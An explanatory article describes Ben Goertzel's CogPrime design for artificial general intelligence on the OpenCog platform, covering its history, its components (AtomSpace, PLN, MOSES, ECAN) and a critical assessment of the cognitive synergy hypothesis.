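# CogPrime and the Cognitive Synergy Hypothesis: OpenCog's Design for Artificial General Intelligence

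## What CogPrime is and where it came from

CogPrime is a design for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can achieve complex goals in many kinds of environment, at or above the human level. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel designed it with a changing group of colleagues, and programmers built part of it on OpenCog, an open-source software platform released in 2008. The design combines several learning and reasoning methods that share a memory. It is based on the cognitive synergy hypothesis, which holds that such methods can together produce a general intelligence that none could reach alone, provided they help each other when one gets stuck.

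Goertzel (2012) presents the CogPrime design in its overview paper, *CogPrime*, as a return to the mid-1950s goal of AI's founders, which was to build thinking machines. The first generation of researchers found that goal too hard for the technology of the time. The field then turned to what the inventor Ray Kurzweil calls narrow AI, systems that handle particular tasks in one domain. A chess program is narrow however well it plays, because its skill does not carry over to running a household.

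CogPrime is also a cognitive architecture, an overall plan for a mind that specifies its kinds of memory, the processes that work on them, and how the parts connect. Research on such architectures tries to develop unified theories of the mind (Langley, 2017, *Progress and Challenges in Research on Cognitive Architectures*). *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) reported that the number of architectures was nearing several hundred and surveyed 84, of which 49 were still under active development.

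The best-known cognitive architectures are probably Soar and ACT-R. Soar works with if-then rules. It searches step by step for a state that solves its problem, and when a chain of rules succeeds, it merges the chain into one new rule for later use. *Engineering General Intelligence, Part 1* (Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller, 2013), a draft of the book that became the fullest statement of CogPrime, classes Soar as a symbolic architecture and describes symbolic architectures as weak at learning and creativity. It contrasts them with "emergentist" architectures such as neural networks, where complex behaviour arises from many simple components. CogPrime is a hybrid of the two. The book criticises most other hybrids for coupling their components too loosely, so that the components pass results to one another but have little effect on how each one works inside.

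CogPrime is a design for artificial general intelligence, not a model of human thought. Goertzel borrows freely from cognitive psychology but departs from it wherever a computer has an advantage. ACT-R, by contrast, does model human thought, and its developers check it against the timing of people's keystrokes and eye movements.

Goertzel and his co-authors also considered other approaches to AGI. They doubted that combining narrow programs would work, because none of those programs generalises across domains. They thought that emulating the brain would have to wait for better scanners, and that artificial evolution might take far too long. In 2010 they had tried to improve Kurzweil's chatbot "Ramona", and they concluded that conversation reveals too little of the mind to be a good starting point. They offer these only as reasons for a small team to spend its time elsewhere.

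### Intelligence with limited resources

Goertzel considers a system generally intelligent if it can achieve complex goals in complex environments using limited resources. The AI theorist Marcus Hutter had shown mathematically that, given enough computing power, a very simple program called AIXI can reach arbitrarily high levels of general intelligence. Goertzel and colleagues therefore argue that the whole difficulty of AGI lies in coping with limited memory and processing time.

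If two systems achieve the same goals, the one that uses fewer resources therefore counts as more intelligent. No real system can be equally good at everything, because systems become efficient by adapting to some goals and environments at the expense of others. Goertzel adapted CogPrime to the everyday human world. He expected a finished system to pass as a person in conversation, graduate from a university (online or in a robot body) and write original scientific papers, though its strengths and weaknesses would differ from a human's.

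CogPrime's design draws on a philosophy of mind that Goertzel calls patternism. It holds that a mind is a system for recognising patterns in itself and in the world, especially patterns about which actions achieve which goals in which contexts. A pattern is a representation of something as something simpler. For example, a short program that reproduces an image is a pattern in that image. The pattern is more intense the more it compresses the image and the fewer errors it makes. Goertzel calls these ideas "optional" for readers of the design and writes that the design's success does not depend on any particular philosophy of intelligence.

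### Three names

Three similar names cause confusion. OpenCog is the platform, which people can also use for other AGI designs or for ordinary applications such as data mining. CogPrime is the design, which a team could in principle build on different software. OpenCogPrime is the partial implementation of CogPrime on OpenCog. The design had no name separate from its software's until the book, when the authors chose "CogPrime" to match "OpenCogPrime". Goertzel later renamed it PrimeAGI.

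The 2013 draft gives two estimates of how much of the design had been implemented. It says in one place that the software covers "only a small fraction" of the design, and two pages later that it covers perhaps a third to a half of the key ideas. Both can be true if many of the ideas existed only in rough form, but the draft gives no count to support either estimate. It is more definite about results, conceding that other programmers could have done everything OpenCogPrime had done by then without the CogPrime architecture, though perhaps less elegantly.

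### From Webmind to the 2014 books

Goertzel conceived the core of the design in 1995 and 1996 as a research fellow at the University of Western Australia. Collaborative work began in 1997 at Intelligenesis, later Webmind Inc., which had a staff of 130 and built the Webmind AI Engine. The company lasted until 2001. A group of its former employees, whom Goertzel calls the "Webmind Diehards", then helped him start Novamente LLC.

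Novamente's main system, the Novamente Cognition Engine, is CogPrime's direct ancestor. *Goertzel CV May 2021* (2021) lists Goertzel as the company's chief executive and chief scientist from 2001 to 2011, with a team of 15 programmers and scientists and two sales staff. Cassio Pennachin, a former vice president for research at Webmind, was his fellow architect. *Artificial General Intelligence*, a volume Goertzel and Pennachin edited, included their engine among the AGI projects of the day. The company also wrote software to control virtual pets in online games, and virtual animals remained a favourite way to test the design.

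In January 2008 the developers released OpenCog, starting from Novamente's source code. Hart and Goertzel (2008), in *OpenCog*, introduced the platform at the first AGI conference, in Memphis that March. The developers' aim, as stated in OpenCog's *The Open Cognition Project*, was to build a thinking machine at the human level and, they hoped, beyond. In the acknowledgements to the 2013 draft, Goertzel thanks the Singularity Institute for AI (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) for OpenCog's seed money, Dan Stoicescu for funds that kept Novamente going, and the financier and convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein for repeated support. He credits a Hong Kong research grant with funding most of the work then under way.

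Writing up the design took as long as developing the software. Goertzel began "the Novamente book" in earnest in 2001, and it grew too long for one book. Parts of it became *The Hidden Pattern* (2006), on patternism, and two technical books on reasoning. The overview paper of October 2012 condensed what remained. *The cogprime architecture for embodied Artificial General Intelligence*, by Goertzel, Ke and colleagues, is a shorter, peer-reviewed version. The full treatment came out in two volumes in March 2014.

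*Engineering General Intelligence, Part 1* (Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller, 2014) covers theory and the path of development in 409 pages. It discusses what intelligence is, surveys rival architectures, gives a formal model of intelligent agents, and sets out stages of cognitive and ethical growth, ending with a roadmap and some speculation about machines that rewrite themselves. *Engineering General Intelligence, Part 2* (Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller, 2014) gives the blueprint in 562 pages and 31 chapters. It describes the software part by part, covering knowledge representation, attention, perception, procedure learning, logical inference and language, then summarizes the case for the whole design. The authors suggest that impatient readers read the first few chapters of Part 1 and then the last two of Part 2.

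### The robot preschool

A CogPrime system would start out knowing little. It might learn its way to adult intelligence by many routes, but the only one people understand well is the one children take, so Goertzel proposes to raise the system in something like a preschool. The pupil could be a robot or a character in a virtual world. The plan in the draft of Part 1 copies the "learning centers" of real preschools: a table of blocks, a circle of chairs for conversation, a collection of objects to handle, a space for ball games, and a corner for acting things out. Teachers would mix instruction with free play, and would correct, reward and demonstrate as well as explain.

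The preschool is also meant to provide a way to measure partial progress toward AGI. Fooling half the judges in a Turing test is too easy to count as being halfway there, and passing half the courses of a degree is too hard, because a machine that could do that would be close to AGI already. Goertzel instead lists areas of competence, from perception and tool use to counting and empathy, and attaches sample tasks to each. In one task, Ben puts a red ball in a red box while Cassio watches. Cassio leaves the room, and Ben moves the ball to a blue box. When Cassio comes back to fetch the ball, the teacher asks the robot to go where Cassio is about to go. A robot that understands other people's beliefs will go to the red box. Good performance in a quarter of the areas would count as interesting progress, in half as very substantial progress, and in nine tenths as being "almost there". Goertzel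 admits that the scale is not rigorous and that someone could game the tests with a program written specifically for them.

The same task appears throughout the paper and the books. A teacher tells the system, "Build me something with blocks that I haven't seen before." After some false starts, it builds an object with a chassis and four wheels, plus a torso, arms and a head, and explains that this is a "car man". Goertzel uses this thought experiment to show nearly every part of the design working at once. According to the theory behind CogPrime, a system that could do this by general learning would not be far from adult human intelligence, though a lot of work would remain. Going from block-building to near-adult intelligence is a very large step, and the claim depends on the theory that the preschool is supposed to test.

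Goertzel also says that the design is hard to test meaningfully until nearly all its parts exist and run together. This may well be true of a tightly integrated system. If so, weak results from a half-built system are only slight evidence against the design, and good results from a single component are hardly any evidence for it.

### Fourteen claims

Goertzel has neither a proof nor a working system to show, so he bases his argument on fourteen key claims. He writes that a reader who accepts them "should probably accept" that the approach is viable, while a reader who rejects one may find some part of the design unacceptable for a related reason. The claims fall into four groups.

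- What general intelligence requires (claims 1–4 and 12). A system can achieve it by using perception and memory to predict which actions will serve its goals. It needs distinct but compatible ways to handle six kinds of memory: facts, skills, events, sensations, goals, and what deserves attention. The processes that serve these memories must be able to turn to each other at a bottleneck without long delays, which is the synergy claim. Memory has to be "glocal", stored partly in single items and partly in patterns across the whole network. And every learning method should favour simple solutions.
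- How to bring the system up (claims 5–8). It should have senses and movements roughly like ours, follow a path roughly like a child's, and learn from a mixture of teaching styles. For language it can begin with ready-made grammatical tools and revise them through experience.
- Which tools to use (claim 10, which has nine parts). They include Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) for reasoning about uncertain facts, the program-learning method MOSES for skills, an artificial economy called ECAN for attention, a simulation engine for remembered and imagined events, and a separate deep learning system for raw perception. A network called the AtomSpace stores much of the knowledge and links the rest.
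- What a mature system would do (claims 9, 11, 13 and 14). It would find large-scale patterns in its own memory and store them as new knowledge. Over time it would form hierarchies of concepts, webs of association, and models of itself and of others. With sensible ethical goals it would reliably behave much better than any human being, and once advanced enough it could radically improve its own software.

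The claims differ a good deal in strength. Those about upbringing are modest, since Goertzel calls a human-like body "a dramatic convenience", not a necessity. Most of the claims about tools are only that a method is "a good way" to do something, or one good way among others. A reader can accept all of these and still doubt that the tools will work together, so the case for CogPrime depends mainly on the claim about synergy. The ethical claim is the boldest. Goertzel bases it on the idea that a system with explicit goals and rational inference would have less conflicted motives than a person. But he also thinks that ethical behaviour can't be guaranteed, and no CogPrime system had developed far enough for an experiment on its ethics to be meaningful.

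An argument that depends on many claims can be weak even when each claim is plausible. If each of the fourteen claims had an independent 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that all of them were true would be about 23 percent. However, the claims are not independent, and Goertzel denies that the project needs all of them. If the design proves flawed after the builders have made substantial progress, he expects their results to suggest how to fix it.

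Goertzel says most of the claims about CogPrime are "only heuristically argued for", because mathematics cannot yet predict how a system this complex will behave and his team had built and taught too little of it to supply convincing evidence. In the 2013 draft, he and his colleagues write that their book "must be rated a failure" if extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof and if having a design for advanced AGI is such a claim. They question the second condition, suspecting that people will look back on AGI as a hard engineering job and wonder why it took so long. Goertzel estimated that a moderate-sized team would need at least dozens of expert human-years to refine, implement and test the software, but no new scientific breakthrough.

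## How the parts of CogPrime work

Each of CogPrime's six kinds of memory has its own main process. Neuroscientists distinguish four of them: declarative, procedural, episodic and sensory memory. Goertzel adds attentional memory, for allocating computing resources in general, and intentional memory, for directing them toward goals.

| Memory | What it holds | Where CogPrime keeps it | Main process |
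|---|---|---|---|
| Declarative | Facts and beliefs | AtomSpace | PLN |
| Procedural | Skills | Small programs | MOSES, or a simpler search for easy problems |
| Episodic | Remembered and imagined events | Simulations, and partly the AtomSpace | Internal simulation engine |
| Sensory | Raw input from the senses | A layered neural network, and partly the AtomSpace | DeSTIN, a deep learning system |
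| Attentional | What deserves processing time and memory | AtomSpace | ECAN |
| Intentional | Goals and subgoals | AtomSpace | PLN and ECAN together |

Goertzel thinks one method could in principle handle all six, but too inefficiently to be practical. As evidence, he cites the brain, where the cerebellum has special structures for skills, and decades of experience in computer science. He concedes that "single approach" is ambiguous. A system that used logic for everything, but searched differently when handling skills than when handling facts, would already meet his requirement, so the claim rules out fewer rival designs than it first appears to.

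### The AtomSpace and truth values

An Atom is either a node, such as the concept "cat", or a link that joins other Atoms. The AtomSpace needs five Atoms to record that cats eat mice:

```
EvaluationLink
    PredicateNode eat
    ListLink
        ConceptNode cat
        ConceptNode mouse
```

The ListLink puts "cat" and "mouse" in order to show that the cat eats the mouse. The EvaluationLink applies "eat" to that ordered pair. In an ordinary network a link joins two nodes, but the EvaluationLink joins a node to another link, which lets the system store statements about statements. A ContextLink, for instance, restricts a whole statement to one setting, as in Goertzel's example that Ben Goertzel is incompetent in the context of golf.

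The English labels are mostly there for human readers. Most Atoms have none and get their meaning entirely from their links. The word "cat" has its own node, separate from the node for the concept, and the link between the two has a strength below 1 because the word has other senses.

In its simplest form, a truth value consists of a strength and a weight of evidence. The strength is usually a probability, so a strength of 0.9 on a link from "bird" to "flies" means that about 90 percent of birds fly. On an EvaluationLink like the one above, the strength is instead a fuzzy value, a degree of truth between 0 and 1. PLN can combine probabilities and fuzzy values.

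The weight of evidence matters because equal strengths can rest on very different amounts of experience. Suppose one virtual dog has begged for food successfully 8 times out of 10, and another 80 times out of 100. Begging would have a strength of 0.8 for both, but the second dog has much better evidence for it. In *Probabilistic Logic Networks*, the technical book on PLN, Goertzel, Iklé and colleagues start from the statistician Peter Walley's way of expressing this difference. After m successes in n observations, Walley gives the probability as a range from m/(n + k) to (m + k)/(n + k), where k sets how quickly the range narrows as evidence comes in. With k at 10, the first dog's range is 0.40 to 0.90 and the second's is 0.73 to 0.82.

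Ranges like these describe worst cases, so in long chains of reasoning they widen at each step until they cover everything from 0 to 1. PLN therefore adds another number, b, and redefines the range so that the system assigns probability b to its estimate lying within it after k more observations. Setting b below 1 keeps the ranges narrow enough to use. However, PLN then has to assume a shape for the underlying probability distributions, and the results may depend on whether that shape suits the problem.

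### PLN: reasoning with uncertain statements

PLN has rules, which determine what statement follows from given premises, and formulas, which calculate the conclusion's truth value. The deduction rule takes "gulls are birds" and "birds fly" and produces "gulls fly". Its formula for the strength of the conclusion is:

s(AC) = s(AB)·s(BC) + (1 − s(AB))·(s(C) − s(B)·s(BC)) / (1 − s(B))

Here s(AB) is the share of As that are Bs, s(BC) is the share of Bs that are Cs, and s(B) and s(C) are the shares of everything under consideration that are Bs and Cs. Suppose s(AB) = 0.8, s(BC) = 0.9, s(B) = 0.4 and s(C) = 0.5. If 90 percent of the As that are Bs are also Cs, they contribute 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The other 20 percent of As lie outside B, so the formula also uses the share of things outside B that are Cs. Cs make up 0.5 of everything, and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 of everything is both B and C. That leaves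 0.14 to spread over the 0.6 outside B, a rate of about 0.23. Multiplying this by 0.2 adds nearly 0.05, for a total of about 0.77.

The calculation assumes that once we know whether something is a B, learning that it is also an A doesn't change its chance of being a C. This is often false. All penguins are birds, so the formula gives penguins the same 90 percent chance of flying as birds in general. Goertzel and colleagues also derive the formula by averaging over all the sets A, B and C that fit the given numbers. But this average treats every arrangement as equally likely, so it gives the same wrong estimate for penguins. They accept that unknown dependencies will make some conclusions inaccurate, and offer a variant that averages only over sets with more realistic shapes.

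The premises can come from different observations. The gulls someone identified as birds may be different animals from the birds someone saw flying. PLN can also use related formulas for less certain kinds of inference. From "gulls are birds" and "gulls fly" it can guess that birds fly, which is induction. From "gulls fly" and "birds fly" it can guess that gulls are birds, which is abduction.

Each of these formulas covers a single inference step. Choosing which steps to take is harder, and PLN does this in two ways. Forward chaining starts from what the system knows, applies a rule that fits, adds the conclusion to the premises, and repeats. Backward chaining starts from a question, such as whether gulls fly, and looks for a rule that could produce the answer. If it picks deduction, it needs some middle term X for which "gulls are X" and "X fly" both hold. Each of these becomes a new question,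 and the process repeats until the search reaches statements the system already has.

In ordinary logic the search can stop at the first complete proof, but in PLN the first chain may give an answer with very little evidence behind it. The search therefore continues along other paths until the weight of evidence passes a threshold. It must divide its effort among branches of unknown value, like a gambler choosing among slot machines. PLN scores each branch it has explored by dividing the weight of evidence gained by the effort used. It picks branches at random, favouring those with high scores, and a "temperature" setting controls how often it tries lower-scoring ones.

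On its own, PLN breaks down because of combinatorial explosion. If ten inferences are possible at every step, there are ten billion chains of ten steps, and nearly all of them are useless. Goertzel and colleagues write that their pruning methods are adequate only for "fairly simple inferences". They meant other parts of the system, including evolutionary learning and attention allocation, to do the rest of the pruning.

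### MOSES: learning small programs

MOSES, short for meta-optimizing semantic evolutionary search, learns skills by evolving programs. Looks designed it in *Competent Program Evolution* (2006), a doctoral thesis at Washington University in St. Louis, to overcome a limit of earlier evolutionary methods. The best earlier methods built a statistical model of what good solutions had in common and used it to decide what to try next. They worked well only when the problem was already expressed as a compact set of adjustable parameters, which programs rarely are. A person could work out suitable parameters by hand for each new problem, but Looks wanted to automate that step.

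Suppose a virtual dog needs a program that predicts when its owner is about to throw a ball. A cycle of MOSES starts from a program that already does fairly well, such as "the owner is holding a ball, or is holding a ball and facing me". MOSES first normalises it, rewriting it in a standard form without redundant parts. Everything after "or" is redundant here, so the program shrinks to "the owner is holding a ball". MOSES then defines a set of possible changes to this program, such as adding "and is facing me" or "and is not sitting down". Each change can be on or off, and each combination gives a different program.

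These switches are the adjustable parameters that the statistical methods need. MOSES tries various combinations and scores each program on how well it predicts past throws, with a penalty for length. If most of the high-scoring programs include "is facing me", the next batch includes it more often. The best programs go into a collection, and one of them becomes the starting point for another cycle.

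Without normalisation, how similar two programs look can be a poor guide to how similarly they behave. Goertzel reports that without a strong form of normalisation, existing learning algorithms could not generalise well from tested programs to untested ones. For easier problems, CogPrime uses hill-climbing, which makes small changes, keeps the ones that help, and restarts from a random place when it gets stuck.

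The programs are written in Combo, a small variant of the programming language LISP. Goertzel thinks Combo suits instructions such as "pick up the cup and hand it to Jim", but he doubts that it suits the finger movements involved, which he would leave to a neural network. Looks reported experiments in which MOSES scaled up and worked on real-world problems. By 2012 Goertzel considered it dramatically better than standard genetic programming on the relevant kinds of problem, but he said its performance on difficult ones needed more study.

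Difficult problems tend to need longer programs, and MOSES breaks down on these when it works alone. For example, if programs only combine inputs with "and" and "or", and there are ten inputs to choose from, there are about 22 million possible programs with five slots for inputs and about 25 quadrillion with ten. Normalising removes many duplicates, but the number still grows very fast with length. Goertzel sees no solution except to use as much prior knowledge as possible, including what worked on related problems. Deciding which old problems are relevant, and what they imply for the new one, often takes the kind of reasoning that PLN does.

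### ECAN: an economy of attention

A large AtomSpace holds far more than PLN and MOSES can examine at once, so ECAN directs them to the useful parts. It does this with two artificial currencies, which Ikle', Pitt and colleagues describe in *Economic Attention Networks*. Short-term importance (STI) represents how urgently an Atom needs processing, and long-term importance (LTI) represents how much it is worth keeping in memory. The two are separate because a fact can be irrelevant now but still worth keeping.

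An Atom receives wages from a central bank when it is useful to PLN or another process. It also pays rent, which rises with its STI. An Atom that stops being useful earns nothing but still owes rent, so it gradually loses importance. Atoms with less than a twentieth of the recent maximum STI pay no rent. The total amount of each currency normally stays constant, although the system can adjust it by taxing Atoms or changing the rent. In the neural networks that ECAN otherwise resembles, total activation can rise or fall freely.

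Atoms also pass importance to one another along Hebbian links, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb. A link's weight is the probability that one Atom is in the attentional focus, given that the other is. The link grows stronger when both Atoms have high STI at the same time. Suppose "ball" has 100 units of STI, with links of weight 0.3 to "fetch" and 0.2 to "owner", and the lowest STI in the network is zero. Without a limit, "ball" would pass 30 units to "fetch" and 20 to "owner". If the system lets an Atom give away at most 40 percent of its STI, it scales these amounts down to 24 and 16, and "ball" keeps 60. When a dog sees a ball, related knowledge therefore becomes more important before any process requests it.

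The attentional focus consists of the Atoms whose STI is above a threshold. In one version of ECAN, only these Atoms spread their importance, while in another, Atoms near the threshold have some chance of doing so. Goertzel compares the focus with human short-term memory, which holds about seven items. CogPrime forms new concepts by grouping Atoms that are often in focus together, so a small focus keeps these groups small and easier to reason about. A forgetting process deletes Atoms with low LTI.

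ECAN also gives the AtomSpace a second way to store knowledge, the global half of the "glocal" memory in Goertzel's list of claims. In a robot that has played with blocks, the concept "tower" has a compact "key" that contains the towers the robot knows best, how to stack blocks, and a few central facts. The concept also has a much larger "map" of weakly associated images, events and procedures that tend to become important together. Activating the key usually activates the map. If the robot lost the key, it could probably, with some effort, rebuild something close to it from the map. Goertzel conjectures that this arrangement will be very powerful because logic can operate on the key and attention on the map.

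ECAN helps PLN by making it more likely to choose inferences that involve Atoms with high STI. If an inference proves useful, its Atoms gain STI and LTI, which makes neighbouring Atoms more likely to be used in the next step. Without input from other processes, though, ECAN can learn only which things tend to occur together, not why.

### Simulation and perception

CogPrime represents remembered events with a simulation engine, like those used in video games. People don't calculate physics accurately when they replay a memory as a "mental movie." A laptop can calculate it reasonably well for everyday scenes, so Goertzel saw no reason to copy the human method. The system could rebuild a remembered scene, change something, and simulate the result. For example, a robot might test a block tower in simulation before building it.

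The simulation engine can be an ordinary one, and CogPrime would benefit as the technology improved. Deciding which simulations to run and when, and then extracting something useful from the results, is difficult. By 2012, Goertzel had tested his ideas about this only in fairly simple situations with virtual pets.

Goertzel doubted that CogPrime's general learning methods could keep up with a live stream of camera images, so he proposed using a different kind of system for raw perception. His example was DeSTIN, a deep learning network that finds patterns in space and time at several levels, from small details to whole objects. The design could use another suitable network instead.

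The simplest arrangement would place DeSTIN between the robot and the AtomSpace as a closed box that turns images into symbols. Goertzel expected this to work reasonably well, but he thought robust robot intelligence would need links between the internal workings of the two systems. In the second volume of their book, Goertzel and colleagues plan to mine DeSTIN's internal states for patterns, use PLN to reason about them, and insert what OpenCog learns into DeSTIN's own library of patterns. Knowledge about what an object probably is could then influence how the system sees it. The robot experiments up to 2012 used much cruder connections.

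### Goals and the cognitive schematic

CogPrime represents goals as Atoms rather than in a separate module, so PLN can reason about them and ECAN can give them STI. A robot in the preschool might have top-level goals such as pleasing the teacher, learning new things, and protecting its body. PLN works out which subgoals would serve these. Goals then pass on some of their STI as "requests for service", in exchange for help achieving them. Goertzel thought this would combine the abstraction of logic with the quick responses of a neural network, but by 2012 he had tried it only in fairly simple cases in a virtual world.

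The different processes meet in the cognitive schematic, a rule of the form:

Context ∧ Procedure → Goal

A cognitive schematic is a rule that if a certain context holds and the system carries out a certain procedure, it can expect to achieve a certain goal, with a truth value that gives the probability. Soar and ACT-R use similar if-then rules, but Goertzel's version makes uncertainty central and lets the system store a schematic with one or two of its parts missing. Most of the system's learning then consists of filling in the missing parts or estimating the probability.

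For example, a virtual dog learning to fetch has the goal of pleasing its owner. The context is that a ball or stick is nearby and the owner is saying "fetch". The dog doesn't yet have a procedure that achieves the goal in that context, so MOSES looks for a program that does. The simulation engine can help by testing candidates in an imagined version of the scene. The result might be a program for running to the ball, picking it up and bringing it back.

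If the dog already has the procedure and the goal, it may need to find the right context. PLN mainly handles this, by reasoning about where the procedure is likely to work. In Goertzel's example, a dog that has got food by begging needs another situation in which begging will work, probably one with a friendly person. For fetching, PLN might infer that a stranger holding a stick would also enjoy the game.

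PLN can also supply new goals. A hungry dog that notices that other dogs often head toward food may adopt the subgoal of following them. When the system lacks a concept it needs to describe a context, a concept-formation process has to invent one. A dog that has trouble predicting which other dogs will be mean might notice what the mean ones have in common and form its own concept of "pit bull".

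When all three parts are in place, PLN estimates how likely the schematic is to work. The dog can look back at earlier times it asked Bob for food. If it has never asked Jim, but Jim resembles Bob in many ways, it can guess that Jim will respond similarly. It can reason about procedures in the same way. If asking Bob for toys worked, asking Bob for food might work too. Running several simulations and counting the successes provides another estimate.

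Often the dog would know only the goal. It would then have to find a context and a procedure that fit each other, which neither MOSES nor PLN can easily do alone, since a program for fetching is of little use if the dog can't tell when to run it. Cases like this call for cognitive synergy, which *Cognitive Synergy between Procedural and Declarative Learning* (Goertzel, Pitt and colleagues, 2011) discusses for these two kinds of learning.

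## The cognitive synergy hypothesis and its tests

PLN and MOSES both have to search through possibilities that multiply too fast for any computer to examine them all, and Goertzel knew of no single algorithm that could produce general intelligence. He proposed the cognitive synergy hypothesis in response, arguing that if no method scales up alone, a system must rely on methods that help each other scale up.

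On this view, earlier AI researchers had many of the right components but combined them badly. Separate communities developed programs for reasoning, learning and perception on different principles and tuned them for different tasks. Goertzel contrasts these programs with the organs of the body, which evolved to work together.

In CogPrime, one process would help another choose the next step in its search. The system stores records of past inferences, and a pattern miner (a program that looks for recurring combinations in stored data) searches them for cases that resemble the current one. If a certain direction usually succeeded in those cases, PLN tries it first. If the system knows too little about an Atom, A, in the current inference to find a match, MOSES can study the things that seem to belong to A and may find that A closely resembles a better-known concept, G. When G is substituted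 for A, the inference may match an earlier one that succeeded or failed. The pattern miner can also help MOSES by finding items that often appear together in its evolved programs and making later programs more likely to combine them.

Whether such help defeats combinatorial explosion depends on how many options it removes. Suppose PLN has ten options at each step and advice from other processes reliably rules out half of them. That cuts the number of ten-step chains from ten billion to about ten million, but there are still about 95 trillion chains of twenty steps. Halving the options only postpones the explosion, and to nearly prevent it, the advice would have to leave just one or two options at most steps. Goertzel expected the synergies to be strong enough but called his reasons "essentially qualitative". By 2012 he had proved no theorems about them and had observed them only in simple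 cases.

### A new playmate

Goertzel illustrates the idea with a robot in the preschool that meets a new playmate, Bob, and tries to work out whether he is likely to become a regular visitor. PLN reasons backward from this question, estimating each possible step's chance of success from the results of similar past inferences. Because the robot knows little about Bob, PLN tries the reasonable options without reaching a confident conclusion and gets stuck.

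PLN can now call on other processes. Concept formation might supply a new category that covers Bob, or the simulation engine might simulate some visits. In Goertzel's example, PLN lists the visitors who became regulars and those who didn't, and MOSES searches for a program that tells the two groups apart. It finds that older men wearing ties tend not to become regulars.

This program answers the question directly if Bob is an older man in a tie, but it doesn't quite apply if he is wearing a tuxedo. In that case, PLN can treat the program as a logical rule, reason that a tuxedo is similar formal dress, and infer that Bob probably won't become a regular either.

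MOSES found a regularity that PLN had no premises for, and PLN extended it to clothes that the rule didn't mention. The conclusion still depends on the assumption that formal dress is what matters. If the men in ties were school inspectors, for example, the robot could infer very little from a tuxedo.

The example also requires less integration than the theory does. PLN passes MOSES a complete task and gets back a complete program, which a loosely coupled hybrid could also do. CogPrime's more distinctive claim is that processes can use each other's intermediate results. MOSES would do this if, for example, it started its search from the inferences about Bob that PLN had tried and abandoned.

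### The weak claim and the strong claim

The hypothesis contains a weak claim and a strong one. The weak claim is that processes can help each other past bottlenecks. This is easy to accept, since any search benefits from a good hint if getting the hint takes less work than it saves. The strong claim is that such help, among the right methods in a suitable architecture and environment, can produce human-level intelligence. Evidence for the weak claim does little to establish the strong one, because every pair of processes might help each other while the whole system still scaled too slowly or lacked something essential.

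Goertzel's wording varies in strength. In their 2011 paper on procedural and declarative learning, Goertzel and colleagues wrote that synergy "may serve as a foundation" for advanced AGI. A year later, Goertzel called it the "secret sauce" needed to create human-level AGI with the technology of the day.

In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) also treat synergy as necessary. In their simplified illustration, human-level AGI needs ten components. A system with eight of them is severely impaired, and one with six or seven can hardly do anything. They don't believe in an exact list of ten, and they expect many routes to AGI, but they think a system on any of these routes would lose most of its ability if it lacked a few of its parts. The success of large language models has since called this view into question.

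They then hypothesise that for any given task, some simple, specialised program will do better than a partly finished AGI, and call this "tricky cognitive synergy". One possible reason, which matched their experience with OpenCog, is that components are harder to build if they must work closely with others. They compare a partly finished AGI to two thirds of a human brain, which may not be much use either, and conclude that developers shouldn't worry much about a lack of impressive intermediate results.

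Goertzel and Wigmore say they would welcome a good test, but their argument makes the strong claim very hard to refute. They predict that partial systems will perform poorly, and a critic who thinks the design is wrong would predict the same. The disagreement would be about the end of development, when Goertzel and Wigmore expect the last few components to bring far larger gains than the first few did. Until a system is nearly complete, researchers can only test whether particular processes help each other.

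Richard Loosemore, who had previously argued that AGI is a complex-systems problem, replied in the comments. He agreed that small changes to a system's design can greatly alter its behaviour, but thought this applied within each component as well as between components. Developers might therefore get stuck with a poor system that no small change would improve. He proposed staying as close as possible to the human design, because evolution had already produced a design in which small changes can bring small improvements. Goertzel accepted that most OpenCog modules were sensitive in this way, but thought careful analysis could still produce a working design. The disagreement matters for CogPrime because CogPrime's design deliberately departs from human cognition.

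### A formal version

Goertzel (2018), in *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, tries to define the idea precisely enough to measure. His model assumes that each process chooses its next step by looking for patterns in the system's history. For every pattern that might appear in the system's future states, it uses four estimates, each between 0 and 1:

- how well the system is likely to achieve its goals if the pattern appears
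- how much evidence supports that estimate
- how likely the process is to bring the pattern about, given some resources
- how much evidence supports that second estimate

Multiplying the four numbers gives a score for the pattern. The process's confidence is the highest score it can find, and its stuckness is 1 minus its confidence. If PLN's best pattern has estimates of 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, its confidence is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.252 and its stuckness is 0.748. A process can be fairly stuck even when each estimate is high, since four estimates of 0.9 give a stuckness of 0.34. The measure depends on the system's own estimates, so a process that is confidently wrong doesn't count as stuck and might never request help.

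Two processes are synergetic, by this definition, if there are many situations in which exactly one of them is stuck. Goertzel calculates an index of synergy by dividing the scale of stuckness into bands. He takes the probability, for each band, that exactly one process is stuck to that degree, then computes a weighted average of these probabilities. With three processes, he counts the situations in which all but one are stuck.

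However, this index measures whether the processes fail at different times, not whether they help each other. Suppose PLN is stuck in 40 percent of situations and MOSES in 50 percent, independently of each other. Exactly one of them will then be stuck half the time, even if they never communicate. The index also omits cases where both are completely stuck but could succeed by working together, which would be the most impressive kind of synergy. Read literally, the formula does count cases where both are badly stuck, as long as their degrees of stuckness fall in different bands.

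Goertzel comes closer to describing actual help with an inequality about costs. In words, for a process A that gets help from a process B, it is:

cost of translating A's problem into B's terms + cost of B solving it + cost of translating the answer back ≪ cost of A solving it alone

The symbol ≪ means "is much less than". In his example, the system has concluded that Bob is nice, and inference might lead directly from there to the conclusion that he is helpful. Or the system could translate "Bob is nice" into a form that evolutionary learning can use, let evolutionary learning reach its own version of "Bob is helpful", and translate that back. If each translation took 5 units of computing resources and the learning took 20, this indirect route would take 30, far less than inference alone if that took 200. But if each translation took 100, the indirect route would take 220, which is more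 than inference alone.

The case for synergy therefore depends on translation between processes being easy to compute, and Goertzel makes two conjectures about when it is. One is that synergetic processes will have many easily computed homomorphisms between their records of how they change the system's state, but far fewer easily computed isomorphisms. A homomorphism is a mapping that can merge details but keeps the connections between things, while an isomorphism keeps everything. Two processes would get stuck in the same situations if they were too alike, and could not use each other's partial results if they had too little in common.

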